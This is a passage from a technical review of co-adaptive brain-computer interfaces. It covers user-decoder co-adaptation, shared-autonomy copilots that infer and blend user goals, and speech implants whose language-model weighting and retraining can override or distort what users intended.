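Nobody can measure a person's encoder directly, so the evidence on effort depends on an estimate. For each stretch of about 20 seconds, Madduri used linear regression to predict muscle activity from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in position and velocity. The regression weights are the estimated encoder, and their overall size is the user's estimated effort.

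Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that these estimates do not identify what the user is doing. When the decoder changes, the cursor visits different places at different speeds, so the regression receives different data. The estimated encoder might then change even if the user still responds in the same way. On this view, the experiment shows how the user and decoder behave together but can't isolate the user's learning.

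Waggoner supports the objection with a theorem that different users can produce identical estimates. The proof compares two users. One always responds to the screen x with u = E\*x. The other responds with u = (E\* + Δ)x, where Δ varies within each 20-second window so that its effects cancel in the regression. For example, the second user might overreact for ten seconds and then underreact for ten. The regression estimates E\* for both users.

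The proof is valid, but it shows that a changing user can look fixed. Because Madduri's estimates changed, the objection requires an example of a fixed user who appears to change. Waggoner's fixed user would not appear to change, because this user follows E\*x exactly and the regression therefore returns E\* in every window with sufficiently varied data, whatever the decoder does. A lasting change in the user would also be hard to hide this way, because the cancellation has to happen again in each window.

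A fixed user can still appear to change in at least two other ways. The first can happen when the user's response to error is nonlinear. Suppose someone's muscle activity matches the size of the error up to 1 but can't exceed 1. Early on, with a poor decoder, the errors are 2 in either direction and the activity is 1, so the regression gives a slope of 0.5. Later the errors shrink to 1 and the slope becomes 1. The user seems to have become twice as responsive, but they followed the same rule throughout.

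The other way comes from the regression itself. Cursor velocity is the decoder's output, which the software computes from the very muscle activity that the regression is trying to predict. With one channel, if v is the target's velocity and r the velocity error, then r = v − Du. Rearranging gives

u = (1/D) v − (1/D) r

This equation holds whatever the user does, even if they twitch at random. The regression gives weights of 1/D and −1/D, so halving the decoder doubles the user's apparent effort. With 64 channels, the same algebra pushes the product of the decoder and the estimated encoder towards values that Madduri interprets as near-perfect tracking.

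The algebra alone can't fully account for the estimated encoders. If it did, they would reproduce cursor velocity perfectly, but in Madduri's data they accounted for about 75 per cent of its variation on average. The shortfall may have arisen because the recorded velocity was slightly misaligned in time with the muscle activity, or because the edge of the screen stopped the cursor. But the bias is in the direction that the game predicts, so it could explain part of the effect of the penalty on effort. Comparing the raw strength of the muscle signals under the two penalties would avoid the problem.

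Two other results, which don't rely on the estimated encoders, suggest that people did adapt. Participants tracked better in the second block of trials than in the first. Both blocks contained the same eight combinations and the decoder restarted from random weights each time, so the improvement most likely came from the participants. Also, cursor velocity is the decoder's weights multiplied by muscle activity, so participants who kept up their cursor speed with smaller weights must have produced stronger activity, or activity that fitted the weights better. Neither result shows what participants were trying to minimise.

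Waggoner's main remedy is to add random probes, which are small, known disturbances to the decoder:

D̃ = D + δ

Because δ is chosen at random, nothing the user did can have caused it. If muscle activity changes in a consistent way shortly after a probe, the user is responding to it. Repeating the probes through a session would show whether that response changes, but would make the cursor slightly erratic. Waggoner also suggests explicit models of the user's hidden state, and longer sessions with fewer restarts, which would help to separate brief adjustments from lasting ones. Even a well-measured response would not establish what the user cares about, because different cost functions can produce the same behaviour.

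### Could a fixed decoder do as well?

If a user and a decoder can disrupt each other's learning, a designer might prefer that only one of them learn. Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, let both learn and gave the decoder an update rule that accounts for the user's learning, which improved co-adaptation in simulation. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argued that the decoder might not need to adapt. Under their assumptions, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best fixed decoder once the user has fully learned to use that decoder.

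Co-adaptation ends with some decoder and some encoder. A designer who could calculate the best such pair in advance could give the user that decoder on the first day and leave them to learn the matching encoder. Adaptation would then be just one way of finding the pair.

The one-channel game gives an extreme example. With λ_E = 0.04, co-adaptation at equal penalties leaves the user with a cost of 0.04. A decoder fixed at D = 2 would let the user relax to an effort of 0.50, bring the cursor to 0.99 and cut the cost to 0.01. In this case the decoder's adaptation makes the user worse off, because the decoder is also minimising a penalty of its own. (The noise that the game leaves out would limit how large a fixed D could usefully be.)

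Merel and colleagues assumed that the user is motivated to minimise the squared error, that the encoder is linear, and that the designer knows the noise in the signals and which encoders the user can learn. They acknowledge that the method could fail if designers can't describe the user's objective or the limits on learning, and point out that co-adaptive decoders depend on the same knowledge, though less explicitly. They also suggest letting users state preferences, such as reversing a direction or having more precision in one movement and less in another. This would give users control over part of the objective.

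Four people tested the idea on a simulated prosthesis. A camera tracked their movements, which drove six artificial neural channels, and the decoder turned those into left and right cursor movements. The researchers put most of the noise on the movements that people would naturally use. In one condition, a user did better by moving a hand up and down to send the cursor sideways. The calculated decoder, which favoured the cleaner channels, beat a decoder fitted to natural movements in nearly all cases. The exceptions came in a condition where two people happened to favour a clean channel from the start. Participants learned the calculated decoder within minutes, which shows that people can learn an unnatural mapping chosen for them. The experiment didn't include a decoder that adapts alongside its user, so it didn't test the claim that co-adaptation can do no better.

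Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that co-adaptation can outperform a fixed decoder. The setting is one in which the possible outputs form a list, as the keys on a screen do, and the decoder never learns which output the user intended. Rabadi proves that co-adaptation wins with probability at least 1 − δ if

L + ℓM √(2T ln(2/δ)) < Σ ε_t

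L is the total loss with co-adaptation over T attempts, and the right-hand side is the lowest total loss the user could expect with the fixed decoder. ℓ measures how much changing one attempt can alter the total, and M grows when attempts depend on one another. Suppose each mistake adds 1 to the loss, attempts are independent and δ is 0.05. Over 1,000 attempts, the square-root term is about 86, so the guarantee applies only if co-adaptation results in at least 86 fewer mistakes than the lowest number the user could expect with the fixed decoder.

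The two results are compatible because Rabadi's concerns any given fixed decoder, possibly a poor one, while the 2015 result concerns the best one available. Rabadi's condition is hard to use because a designer would have to know how well the user could eventually do with a decoder the user may never have tried. Rabadi concedes that this information is generally not accessible.

For an implant, change over time probably matters more than either theorem. The 2015 result describes where learning ends and assumes that the signals' statistical properties stay the same. With the drift that Wilson and colleagues measured, the best decoder in January may be nearly useless by February. A user may also adapt so closely to one decoder that they do worse without it, a risk known as neuroadaptive overfitting.

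### An interface with no assumed goal

The Washington decoder needs a target to calculate its error. In *Enhancing Co-Adaptive Myoelectric Interfaces with Eye Tracking*, Chou, Madduri and colleagues (2025) added a measure of where the user is looking. Madduri explains that gaze can replace the assigned target, so the decoder could adapt while someone draws or scrolls. But people also look at things they don't want to move towards, such as a clock in the corner of the screen.

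Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, dispensed with the target altogether. They imagined trying to help an alien whose language and wishes are unknown, and asked what could still distinguish a good interface from a bad one. Their answer is that people give more orderly commands when an interface makes sense to them. The algorithm therefore looks for the interface with the highest mutual information between the user's command x and the change it brings about, from state s to state s′:

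I(x; (s, s′)) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

H(x) is the entropy of the commands, a measure of how varied they are. The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the command once someone has seen what happened. If a user gives four commands equally often, H(x) is 2 bits. If each command has a distinct effect, no uncertainty remains and the interface scores 2. If the user gives commands at random and the interface ignores them, the interface scores 0.

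In the main test, 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by a random angle. The algorithm tried up to 30 angles with each person, with ten short attempts per angle. Although it never used the targets, it found mappings that let people reach them much faster than random rotations did. The score and actual performance had a rank correlation of 0.87. The algorithm mostly settled on either a normal mouse or one rotated by 180 degrees. Reddy and colleagues say that users find the reversed mouse easy to understand, and it resembles the mirror-image solution of the Washington game. Most people would presumably still choose the normal mouse.

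The formula explains less of this success than it seems to. Reddy and colleagues add two terms, one that penalises erratic commands in a given state and one that rewards influence over the next state, but the penalty cancels out in the sum. A rotated mouse is perfectly reversible, so an observer who knows the angle can work out the command from the movement, however confused the user is. Exact mutual information would then depend only on how varied the commands are. The rotation may have mattered because confused users got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have the same effect, or because the program that estimated the score could fit orderly behaviour more easily.

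The algorithm's designer must also decide how long after a command to measure its effects. Reddy and colleagues scored recordings of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, in which a software assistant prevented crashes by overriding many of the players' commands. The assistant helped but scored badly, because the players' commands had little influence on what happened in the next moment. When the researchers instead measured influence on the end of the game, the correlation between score and success became positive. They found the right interval by comparing the scores with the true results, which a designer who doesn't know the user's goal could not do. Choosing the interval amounts to choosing whether the decoder serves the user's movements or the outcome.

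Most importantly, the score measures how much influence a user has, whether or not they want it. Suppose someone uses one of four commands 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time. An interface that carries out every command perfectly scores only 0.24 bits for this person. An interface that kept drifting off course could score higher, because the user would have to keep making varied corrections. The formula has no term for effort, so this extra work would not lower the score.

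In a last demonstration, Reddy played Lunar Lander with hand gestures through an interface that the algorithm had built from scratch. After 200 games, the interface gave Reddy enough control to avoid most crashes and sometimes land. Reddy could not fire the left thruster without also firing the main engine. That did not matter for landing, because the craft had to come down anyway and Reddy could alternate between the two sides, but a player who wanted to drift sideways could not have done so.

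## The UCLA copilot: software that guesses the goal and helps reach it

ReFIT and its successors used targets only to train the decoder. In other systems, software infers the goal while the user is steering, chooses an action, and combines it with the user's command. Engineers call this shared autonomy, and some call the software a copilot.

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two copilots from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one for a cursor and one for a robotic arm. Both work with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG needs no surgery, but its signal is much noisier than an implant's, so the software has to do more.

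### Decoding leg movements from the scalp

Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down by a spinal cord injury. Each cursor direction corresponded to an action. To send the cursor left, for example, a user moved or tried to move the left leg. A neural network recognised the action in the EEG, and a Kalman filter similar to ReFIT's converted the network's output into a cursor velocity. The team also evaluated two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day but did not continue with them because their attempted leg movements did not show up clearly enough in the EEG, so the results describe only people whose signals were already usable.

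People look at the place they want to reach, and EEG picks up electrical signals from eye movements, so a decoder could learn to follow the eyes. To prevent this, the team trained the decoder on a task in which an instruction such as "Left Leg" appeared at one of eight random places on the screen, and the cursor moved towards the instruction only if the decoded action matched it. The researchers then tried to infer the instruction's position from the network's internal activity and did no better than chance, which is good evidence that the decoder responded to the action and not to the gaze.

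### Two copilots

The cursor copilot is a neural network with a memory of its recent inputs, so it can use the course of a movement as well as its current direction. The team trained it for 1.2 million steps by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a reward that its designers define. The team says the copilots are meant to help users achieve task goals, so the objective comes from the task rather than from anything users have said about the help they want.

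The arm copilot follows a simpler rule. A camera films the table, and a program searches the picture for objects that match the written descriptions "small cube" and "cross". Every match is a possible goal. The user steers the hand horizontally, while software controls its height, lowering it as it approaches a block or a cross. Once the hand comes within 2.54 centimetres of one, the software picks up or puts down the block. It then waits five seconds before it can act again.

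In four of the paralysed man's trials, the rule also took account of the direction in which his signal was moving the arm. This version twice failed to put a block on a cross that the hand had reached, and once picked up the wrong block. The simpler rule crudely assumes that the user wants whatever the hand is close to, but the user can at least predict what it will do.

### Results with and without help

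In the cursor task, a target appeared at one of eight places around a circle, and the participant had 24 seconds to reach it and stay on it for half a second. With the copilot, the man with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. (The team's data-set record, *Data* (2025), had given 4.3 a few months earlier.)

In the first arm task, participants moved one block to one cross. Without the copilot, they had to hover over a spot to make the arm pick up or release a block.

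| Participant | Successful trials without the copilot | Successful trials with it |
|---|---|---|
| Man with paralysis | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First participant without paralysis | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer task, participants had to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order. They could undo a wrong placement by picking the block up again. The man with paralysis finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

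Neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the study had only one patient and that its tasks did not simulate daily life.

### Blending a command with a prediction

The arm copilot takes over completely at a fixed distance. Others share control throughout the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that one formula covers many such arrangements:

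u = (1 − α) · u_user + α · u_assist

Here u_user is the velocity the user commands, u_assist is the velocity that would take the device to the predicted goal, and α is the software's share of control, from 0 to 1. For horizontal movement of UCLA's arm, α is 0 until the hand is within 2.54 centimetres of a goal and 1 after that.

Suppose someone wants to put a cup down on an empty part of the table, but the only goal on the software's list is a coaster 10 centimetres to the right. Let x be the hand's distance to the right of the spot the user wants. If the user and the software each command a speed proportional to the distance they still want to cover, the blend is

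u = (1 − α)(−x) + α(10 − x) = 10α − x

and the hand comes to rest at x = 10α. To bring it to the right spot, the user has to aim 10α/(1 − α) centimetres to the left of it.

| Software's share α | Where the hand stops if the user aims at the spot | How far left of the spot the user must aim to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 cm to the right | 2.5 cm |
| 0.5 | 5 cm to the right | 10 cm |
| 0.8 | 8 cm to the right | 40 cm |
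| 1 | On the coaster | No aim will do it |

At low α, the user can offset the wrong prediction with a small correction. At an α of 0.8, they may have to aim at a point beyond the edge of the table. If the software also released objects automatically within 2.54 centimetres of a goal, as UCLA's does, the cup would end up on the coaster.

An obvious remedy is to let α depend on how confident the software is, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, had already proposed. Their 2013 user study suggested that α should also depend on the context and on the particular user. But a measure of confidence can itself be misleading. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, tested a form of blending that measures confidence by the distance d to the nearest listed target:

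confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

D is the distance at which assistance begins. If α equals this confidence, the hand's speed towards the coaster, anywhere within that distance, is

u = (10 − x)(1 − 10/D)

With D at 8 centimetres, the empty spot the user wants lies outside the zone of assistance, and the hand stays at that spot. With D at 20, the speed is positive all the way, so the hand goes to the coaster even though the user keeps aiming at the empty spot. The software starts with half the control, and its share grows as it pulls the hand closer to the coaster.

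### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending of this kind helps only once the software has settled on a goal. Javdani and colleagues wanted to help earlier. Their method keeps a fixed list of goals and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability b(g) of each goal g from the user's commands. For every action a that the robot could take, it estimates Q_g, the cost of acting that way and then finishing the task if g is the goal. It then looks for the action with the lowest average cost:

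Q(b, a, u) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

where x is now the state of the robot and u the user's command. The cost includes a penalty for departing from that command. The name, hindsight optimisation, refers to a simplifying assumption that the true goal will become known at the next step. Because of this assumption, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

Two objects might lie ahead of the robot, one 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right, each exerting a pull of strength 1 weighted by the probability that it is the goal. If they are equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel and the robot moves forward with a pull of 0.71. If the right-hand object has a probability of 0.8, the forward pull stays the same and a pull of 0.42 to the right is added. The robot can therefore make progress without knowing which object the user wants, and even before the user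 has given a command.

For a user who wants neither object, the forward push is wrong from the start. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, which leaves no room for the possibility that the user wants none of them. Designers could add a "none of these" entry that provides no assistance. If that entry had a probability of 0.6, the forward push would drop to 0.28.

Javdani and colleagues did avoid another error by inferring the goal only from the user's commands. If the software had used the hand's path, its own assistance would have counted as evidence for whichever goal it already rated most likely. The self-calibrating keyboard of Jarosiewicz and colleagues lacked this protection because it selected its training data by the cursor's path.

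Ten people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to make a robotic arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimisation, they finished faster (p = 0.006) and gave less input (p = 0.021) than with confidence-based blending. They knew they were faster but still leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). With so few people, this preference was not statistically significant. They also felt less in control with hindsight optimisation, although their ratings of whether the robot did what they wanted differed less between the two methods.

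Some participants fought the assistance. Others let the robot do most of the work and only corrected it, and one of them never steered along one of the three axes. The method assumes that people ignore the assistance when they give commands. When they rely on it, their commands carry less information about where they want to go.

### What a hit on an assigned target shows

In the UCLA experiments and in Javdani's, the researchers always assigned a goal that the software could help with. If the user followed the instructions, a hit means that the device did what the user was trying to do. But users could not choose an empty part of the table as their goal, so the hit rate doesn't measure how well the device serves goals that the software doesn't list. It may not even show that the user chose the target.

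A program that receives no brain signal but knows the eight possible target positions in UCLA's cursor task could hit every target, if stopping in the wrong place carries no penalty. It would visit the positions one after another and wait half a second at each. At 5 centimetres a second, this would take about 14 seconds, well within the 24-second limit. There is no reason to think that UCLA's copilot behaved like this, but a rise in hits alone cannot rule out that the software is doing much of the choosing.

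The arm results are better evidence, because a trial in the first task ended as soon as the participant put a block down anywhere. Software that picked a block and a cross at random would find the assigned pair on average once in 16 attempts, or twice in 32. The man with paralysis succeeded ten times, so his signal must have guided the arm on a good share of the trials. Without the copilot, he probably lacked the precision to finish.

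A more direct test is to replace the user's signal with one recorded during an attempt to reach a different goal. If the user's signal determines which goal the device moves toward, it should now move toward the other one.

### NI-ACT: reading the goal once

In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a system that takes only the goal from brain activity and leaves the rest to the robot. One network decodes the direction of the intended reach from a short stretch of motor cortex activity. A second program, trained on 207 demonstrations, then uses camera images to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. The system decodes the intention once and keeps it for the whole attempt, which can last about 23 seconds. The neural recordings came from monkeys making ordinary reaches. The robot was simulated, and the monkeys never saw it.

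Each scene had three cubes in three of seven possible directions. In the demonstrations, each cube in a layout was the target once, so the target could not be predicted from the picture. In the first test, the robot lifted the intended cube in 27 of 30 scenes and never lifted a wrong one. The neural signal clearly determined which cube it lifted, because when the researchers swapped in a signal for another direction, the robot never lifted the original target. In 16 of those scenes, the new direction also held a cube, and the robot lifted that cube in 13 and nothing in the other three.

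The researchers also compared two brain areas in a maze task, where the monkey often had to start moving in a different direction from its goal. Signals from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, led to 102 successful grasps out of 132. Signals from the primary motor cortex over the same period led to 70. This fits the idea that electrode placement partly determines which level of intention a decoder can read, though the comparison comes from one session with one animal.

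A detailed code of 128 numbers worked better than a simple label for the direction, with 107 successful grasps against 91. The benefit came from the code's format rather than from finer information about what the monkey wanted, because one standard code per direction did as well as the code from each individual trial.

Reading the intention once stops noise from building up along the path, but it also means that a wrong reading lasts for the whole attempt and that a user who changes their mind can't change the goal partway through. In another monkey, the system acted on neural activity from the half-second before the signal to move and completed 20 of 30 grasps. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage for people who cannot move. But someone may prepare a reach and then decide against it, and a robot that acts on the preparation would carry it out anyway. The study had no user in the loop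 and no continuous decoder for comparison, so it could not show whether people would find this kind of control easier.

### The case for assistance

For someone who cannot or will not have brain surgery, the alternative to a copilot may be a device that barely works. Kao hopes that assisted EEG systems will let people with paralysis regain some independence without the risks of an implant. UCLA Samueli goes further in its announcement, saying that the risks and costs of implants still outweigh their benefits. That seems too sweeping, given how much the man in Card and colleagues' study used his speech implant. But the central argument is sound. Someone who never gets the block to the cross gains little from controlling every centimetre of the movement.

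Fernández adds that once the goal is known, the rest of a movement often follows a set pattern, so software can take over that part and reduce mental effort. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), ten people with spinal cord injuries used a wheelchair-mounted arm over three weeks. Those who used the autonomous mode finished in about the same time as those who steered manually and with significantly less effort, but their satisfaction did not increase correspondingly.

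*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of assistance. Thirty healthy people worked in pairs, each controlling a robot in a simulated kitchen to serve themselves an assigned meal and drink. In assisted teleoperation, they drove the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it and imagined a movement to choose an action. In shared autonomy, they picked a destination and the robot drove itself there. In full automation, they chose only the food and drink, using EEG, and the robot did the rest.

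| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Full automation had by far the lowest workload, and participants generally preferred it for routine tasks. The number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between shared autonomy and full automation. Douglas and colleagues conclude that shared autonomy preserved the users' sense of agency, but the evidence is weak. Felt control differed across the three levels overall (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The comparison closest to significance was between shared autonomy and full automation (p = 0.065).

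The design also favoured shared autonomy, because in that mode users selected objects with a reliable eye tracker. In full automation they depended on EEG, which identified the imagined movement correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A pair had to make four two-way choices, and at 59 per cent each they would get all four right only 12 per cent of the time.

Users probably succeeded because they could correct the system by clenching their jaws. A clench while the system displayed its choice switched it to the other option, and the software recognised clenches with 96 per cent accuracy. If users noticed every mistake, each choice would come out right about 96 per cent of the time, and all four 85 per cent of the time, even if a coin toss replaced the EEG. In this experimental condition, the muscle signal may have reflected the users' wishes better than the brain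 signal did.

Switching works only if the user wants one of the two options. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), the user looks at an object for three seconds and then selects "Place" or "Use" by imagining an arm movement. Looking away cancels the selection if the system has not yet chosen an action, but after that it makes the robot carry out the opposite action. The 18 healthy participants had nearly perfect success rates and rated the system as easy to use, but their tasks always called for one of the two actions. Once the system had chosen an action, someone who wanted to leave an oven alone could not have stopped the robot by looking away.

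### How much control people want

Earlier research often found that people want more control than an efficient system gives them. In *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) cite studies in which users became frustrated when it was obvious that the machine had taken over. Zeng's team therefore blended the user's and the machine's commands continuously instead of switching between them. Javdani and colleagues had expected people to accept less control in return for speed, because in the studies where users preferred control, such as Kim's, autonomy had saved no time. Their own participants did save time but still tended to prefer the method that gave them more control.

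Unpredictability may explain part of this. One of Javdani's participants complained of unplanned motion, while another began to like the method after learning how it behaved. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), a participant born with a limb difference in both arms felt most comfortable with manual control because it was predictable. The same participant would have preferred the autonomous mode for daily life if it were more reliable. Across all participants in that study, a hybrid mode took the least effort and manual control caused the least frustration.

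Assistance does not have to reduce the feeling of control. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people felt less in control when the assistance allowed little variation in how they drove. With looser assistance, their sense of agency did not differ significantly from when they drove unaided, and they rated the wheelchair as more useful.

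If people differ this much, the designer can let each user choose α. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much a robotic arm assisted them. The researchers deliberately left open what users should optimise, so each person could weigh speed, effort and control as they liked, and all 17 settled on a level. An adjustable setting like this would also help the person with the cup, as long as they could turn α down before the hand reached the coaster.

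## Speech implants and spellers with language models

If a robotic arm keeps drifting towards the wrong object, its user can reduce the software's share of control, provided the designers have included a setting for it. In a speech decoder, the comparable setting is the weight given to a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is in its context. Here the possible goals are the words in a vocabulary, and a wrong prediction produces a fluent sentence that the user didn't mean to say.

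The speech implant that Card and colleagues built at the University of California, Davis, has an unusually long record of daily use. Over nearly two years, Casey Harrell used it at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He kept a full-time job and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. His alternatives had been a head-controlled mouse, at 6.3 words a minute, and interpreters who could understand his speech, at 6.8. In Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell calls the speech decoder only half of the puzzle, because he also needed a computer mouse before he could work independently.

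### From attempted speech to a confirmed sentence

1. Harrell tries to speak. At first he did so aloud, but he later switched to mouthing the words silently, which takes him less effort.
2. The neural network and the language model turn his brain activity first into probabilities for 39 speech sounds, or phonemes, and then into words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, which appear on the screen as he goes.
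3. When he stops, the software processes the whole utterance again. A larger model of short word sequences picks out the 100 most likely sentences, and a large language model then rescores them, as the team explains in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026). With the newest decoder, this typically takes 1.8 seconds.
4. Harrell can correct the sentence and rate it. He can then have the computer type it or speak it in a synthetic voice, which the team modelled on his own voice before the illness.

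Most speech implants use one program for the sounds and another for the sentence, according to *Decoding inner speech with an end-to-end brain-to-text neural interface* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025).

The words appear while Harrell is still speaking, so someone in the room can read a sentence before he has approved it. He can still hold back the voice and the typed text.

### Accuracy in tests and at home

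When Harrell vocalised sentences he was copying from a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right, at about 31 words a minute. Speaking silently was faster, at about 50 words a minute, but accuracy was lower, at 96.5 per cent.

At home, where his own rating was the only check, the researchers asked him to choose "correct" only if every word matched what he had tried to say, down to "cat" versus "cats". For "mostly correct" he used his own rule, that at least two thirds of the words had to be right. The paper's headline figure, that 92 per cent of his sentences were at least mostly correct, depends on that rule. One sentence he rated "mostly correct" read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". It is good English, and a listener could not have told which words were wrong.

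The sentences he produced at home averaged 10.7 words. If 96.5 per cent of words were decoded correctly and the errors were independent, about 68 per cent of sentences that long would have no errors. The actual figure was 53.3 per cent before corrections. Part of the gap comes from older decoders, tiredness and long utterances. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy was not consistently as high in free conversation as with prompted sentences.

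In Card and colleagues' supplement, Harrell says that the decoder does worse with utterances of three words or fewer, which give it little context. He also suspects that most of the completely wrong sentences come from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". These are one man's impressions rather than measurements, but they are what one would expect from a system that relies on context and favours common words.

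### Correcting a sentence

The team added correction tools over the course of the study. From day 227 after surgery, Harrell could choose among the five most likely sentences. From day 462 he could replace single words from a list of alternatives that fitted the context, and from day 505 he could insert and delete words. On day 565 the team added a full keyboard that he operates with his eyes or the neural cursor, for text such as web addresses. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface in detail.

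He fully repaired 23,566 sentences, changing an average of 1.33 words per 10.5-word sentence. He estimates that he gets a sentence entirely right in 30 to 40 per cent of attempts, which would mean roughly two failed repairs for every success. He began checking every sentence with a single mistake only after the researchers told him how important it was. He turns the rating screen off three or four times a week, sometimes because he has moved too far from the eye tracker and sometimes because he wants to be able to speak quickly in an emergency.

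*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers the objection that language models turn users into supervisors, who must keep watching for plausible mistakes. Harrell's experience partly supports this objection. But he chose this device over his other options, and at six words a minute he would have produced far fewer sentences to check.

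When a user confirms a sentence that matches the words he tried to say, there is little doubt that the sentence is his own, because he is comparing it with something he already had in mind. This is less certain when he replaces a word by choosing from a list. If the word he wanted isn't there, he may settle for a similar one from alternatives that a language model chose.

### How much the language model counts

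Decoders of this kind typically rank each candidate sentence W with a score that adds two logarithms:

score(W) = log P(signal | W) + λ log P(W)

The first term is the neural evidence, the second is the prior from the language model, and λ is the prior's weight. With λ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. Designers may have good reason to choose another value. For example, the implant's earlier network gave a reading every 80 milliseconds but based each one on the last 280 milliseconds. Neighbouring readings therefore overlapped, and adding them as if they were independent would overstate the evidence. Designers usually look for the λ that gives the fewest word errors on a set of test sentences.

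Suppose someone tries to say "Call Maeve". Only the first consonant distinguishes this from "Call Dave", and Dave is a much more common name. The table uses made-up values and natural logarithms.

| Candidate | Neural evidence | Language model | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Maeve (intended) | −2 | −11 | **−7.5** | −13 |
| Call Dave | −5 | −7 | −8.5 | **−12** |

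The recording favours Maeve by about 20 to 1, and the language model favours Dave by about 55 to 1. The decoder picks the phrase with the higher score, so the same recording from the same user produces "Call Maeve" at the lower weight and "Call Dave" at the higher one. The switch comes at λ = 0.75. A designer who tuned λ on ordinary sentences might well find that λ = 1 gave fewer errors overall and never come across a case like this one.

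In this example the right sentence would probably come second on the list of alternatives, so Harrell could still pick it. Context could also help, because since day 361 his system has passed recent sentences to the language model. If an earlier mention of Maeve made her name ten times more likely, its score at λ = 1 would rise to about −10.7, above Dave's. An earlier conversation about Dave would have the opposite effect. For a word outside the vocabulary, P(W) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the system can't produce the word however clear the recording is, and the user has to spell it out.

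Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, warn that systems which decode high-level content, such as meanings, may let the language model dominate the neural evidence, while systems that decode low-level features are more exposed to noise and drift. Zhang and He's team proposes training the whole chain from brain activity to text as one system, which may improve accuracy but could leave no separate λ to turn down.

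Harrell can already adjust his cursor's speed and click sensitivity, and he can switch a profanity filter on or off. A dial for λ would be a similar control. He might turn it down when talking about people with unusual names and up when he is tired.

### Retraining on confirmed sentences

The speech decoder retrains in the background while Harrell uses it. Its intent labels come from prompted sentences and from sentences at home that he has confirmed as correct, repairing them first if necessary. The software converts each sentence to phonemes and adjusts the network to make those phonemes more likely, given the recording. About two thirds of new sentences go into training and the rest into a test set, and the software keeps a new version of the network only if it does better on the test set.

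Harrell's confirmation is a safeguard, and he told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating button for less than 1 per cent of sentences. But mistaken confirmations wouldn't show up in the test set, since its labels come from the same ratings. Suppose a less careful user lets "Call Dave" pass in three out of ten attempts at "Call Maeve". A network trained on those labels would tend to favour "m" over "d" in that name by only seven to three, however clear the recording, which would cut the advantage in neural evidence from 3 to about 0.85. The system would then choose "Dave" even with λ at 0.5. The language model's guess would have become part of the system's neural evidence, so turning down λ would no longer remove it.

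The damage would probably be smaller in practice, because the same "m" occurs in "my", "me" and "more", and correct labels for those words would counteract the error. How far the network could learn an exception for "Maeve" depends on how much of the surrounding activity it uses.

A less obvious bias comes from the sentences left out of training. Harrell rated about a third of his home sentences as either mostly correct or incorrect, so they never became training labels. If he is right that his most exact words fail most often, the decoder gets the fewest new examples of those words. Prompted sentences could supply more examples if they included words he chose himself.

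He also can't see whether the retraining is working. On day 412 the team fixed a major bug in the background retraining code, and accuracy at home improved immediately. By then he had been using the system independently and rating sentences for more than four months.

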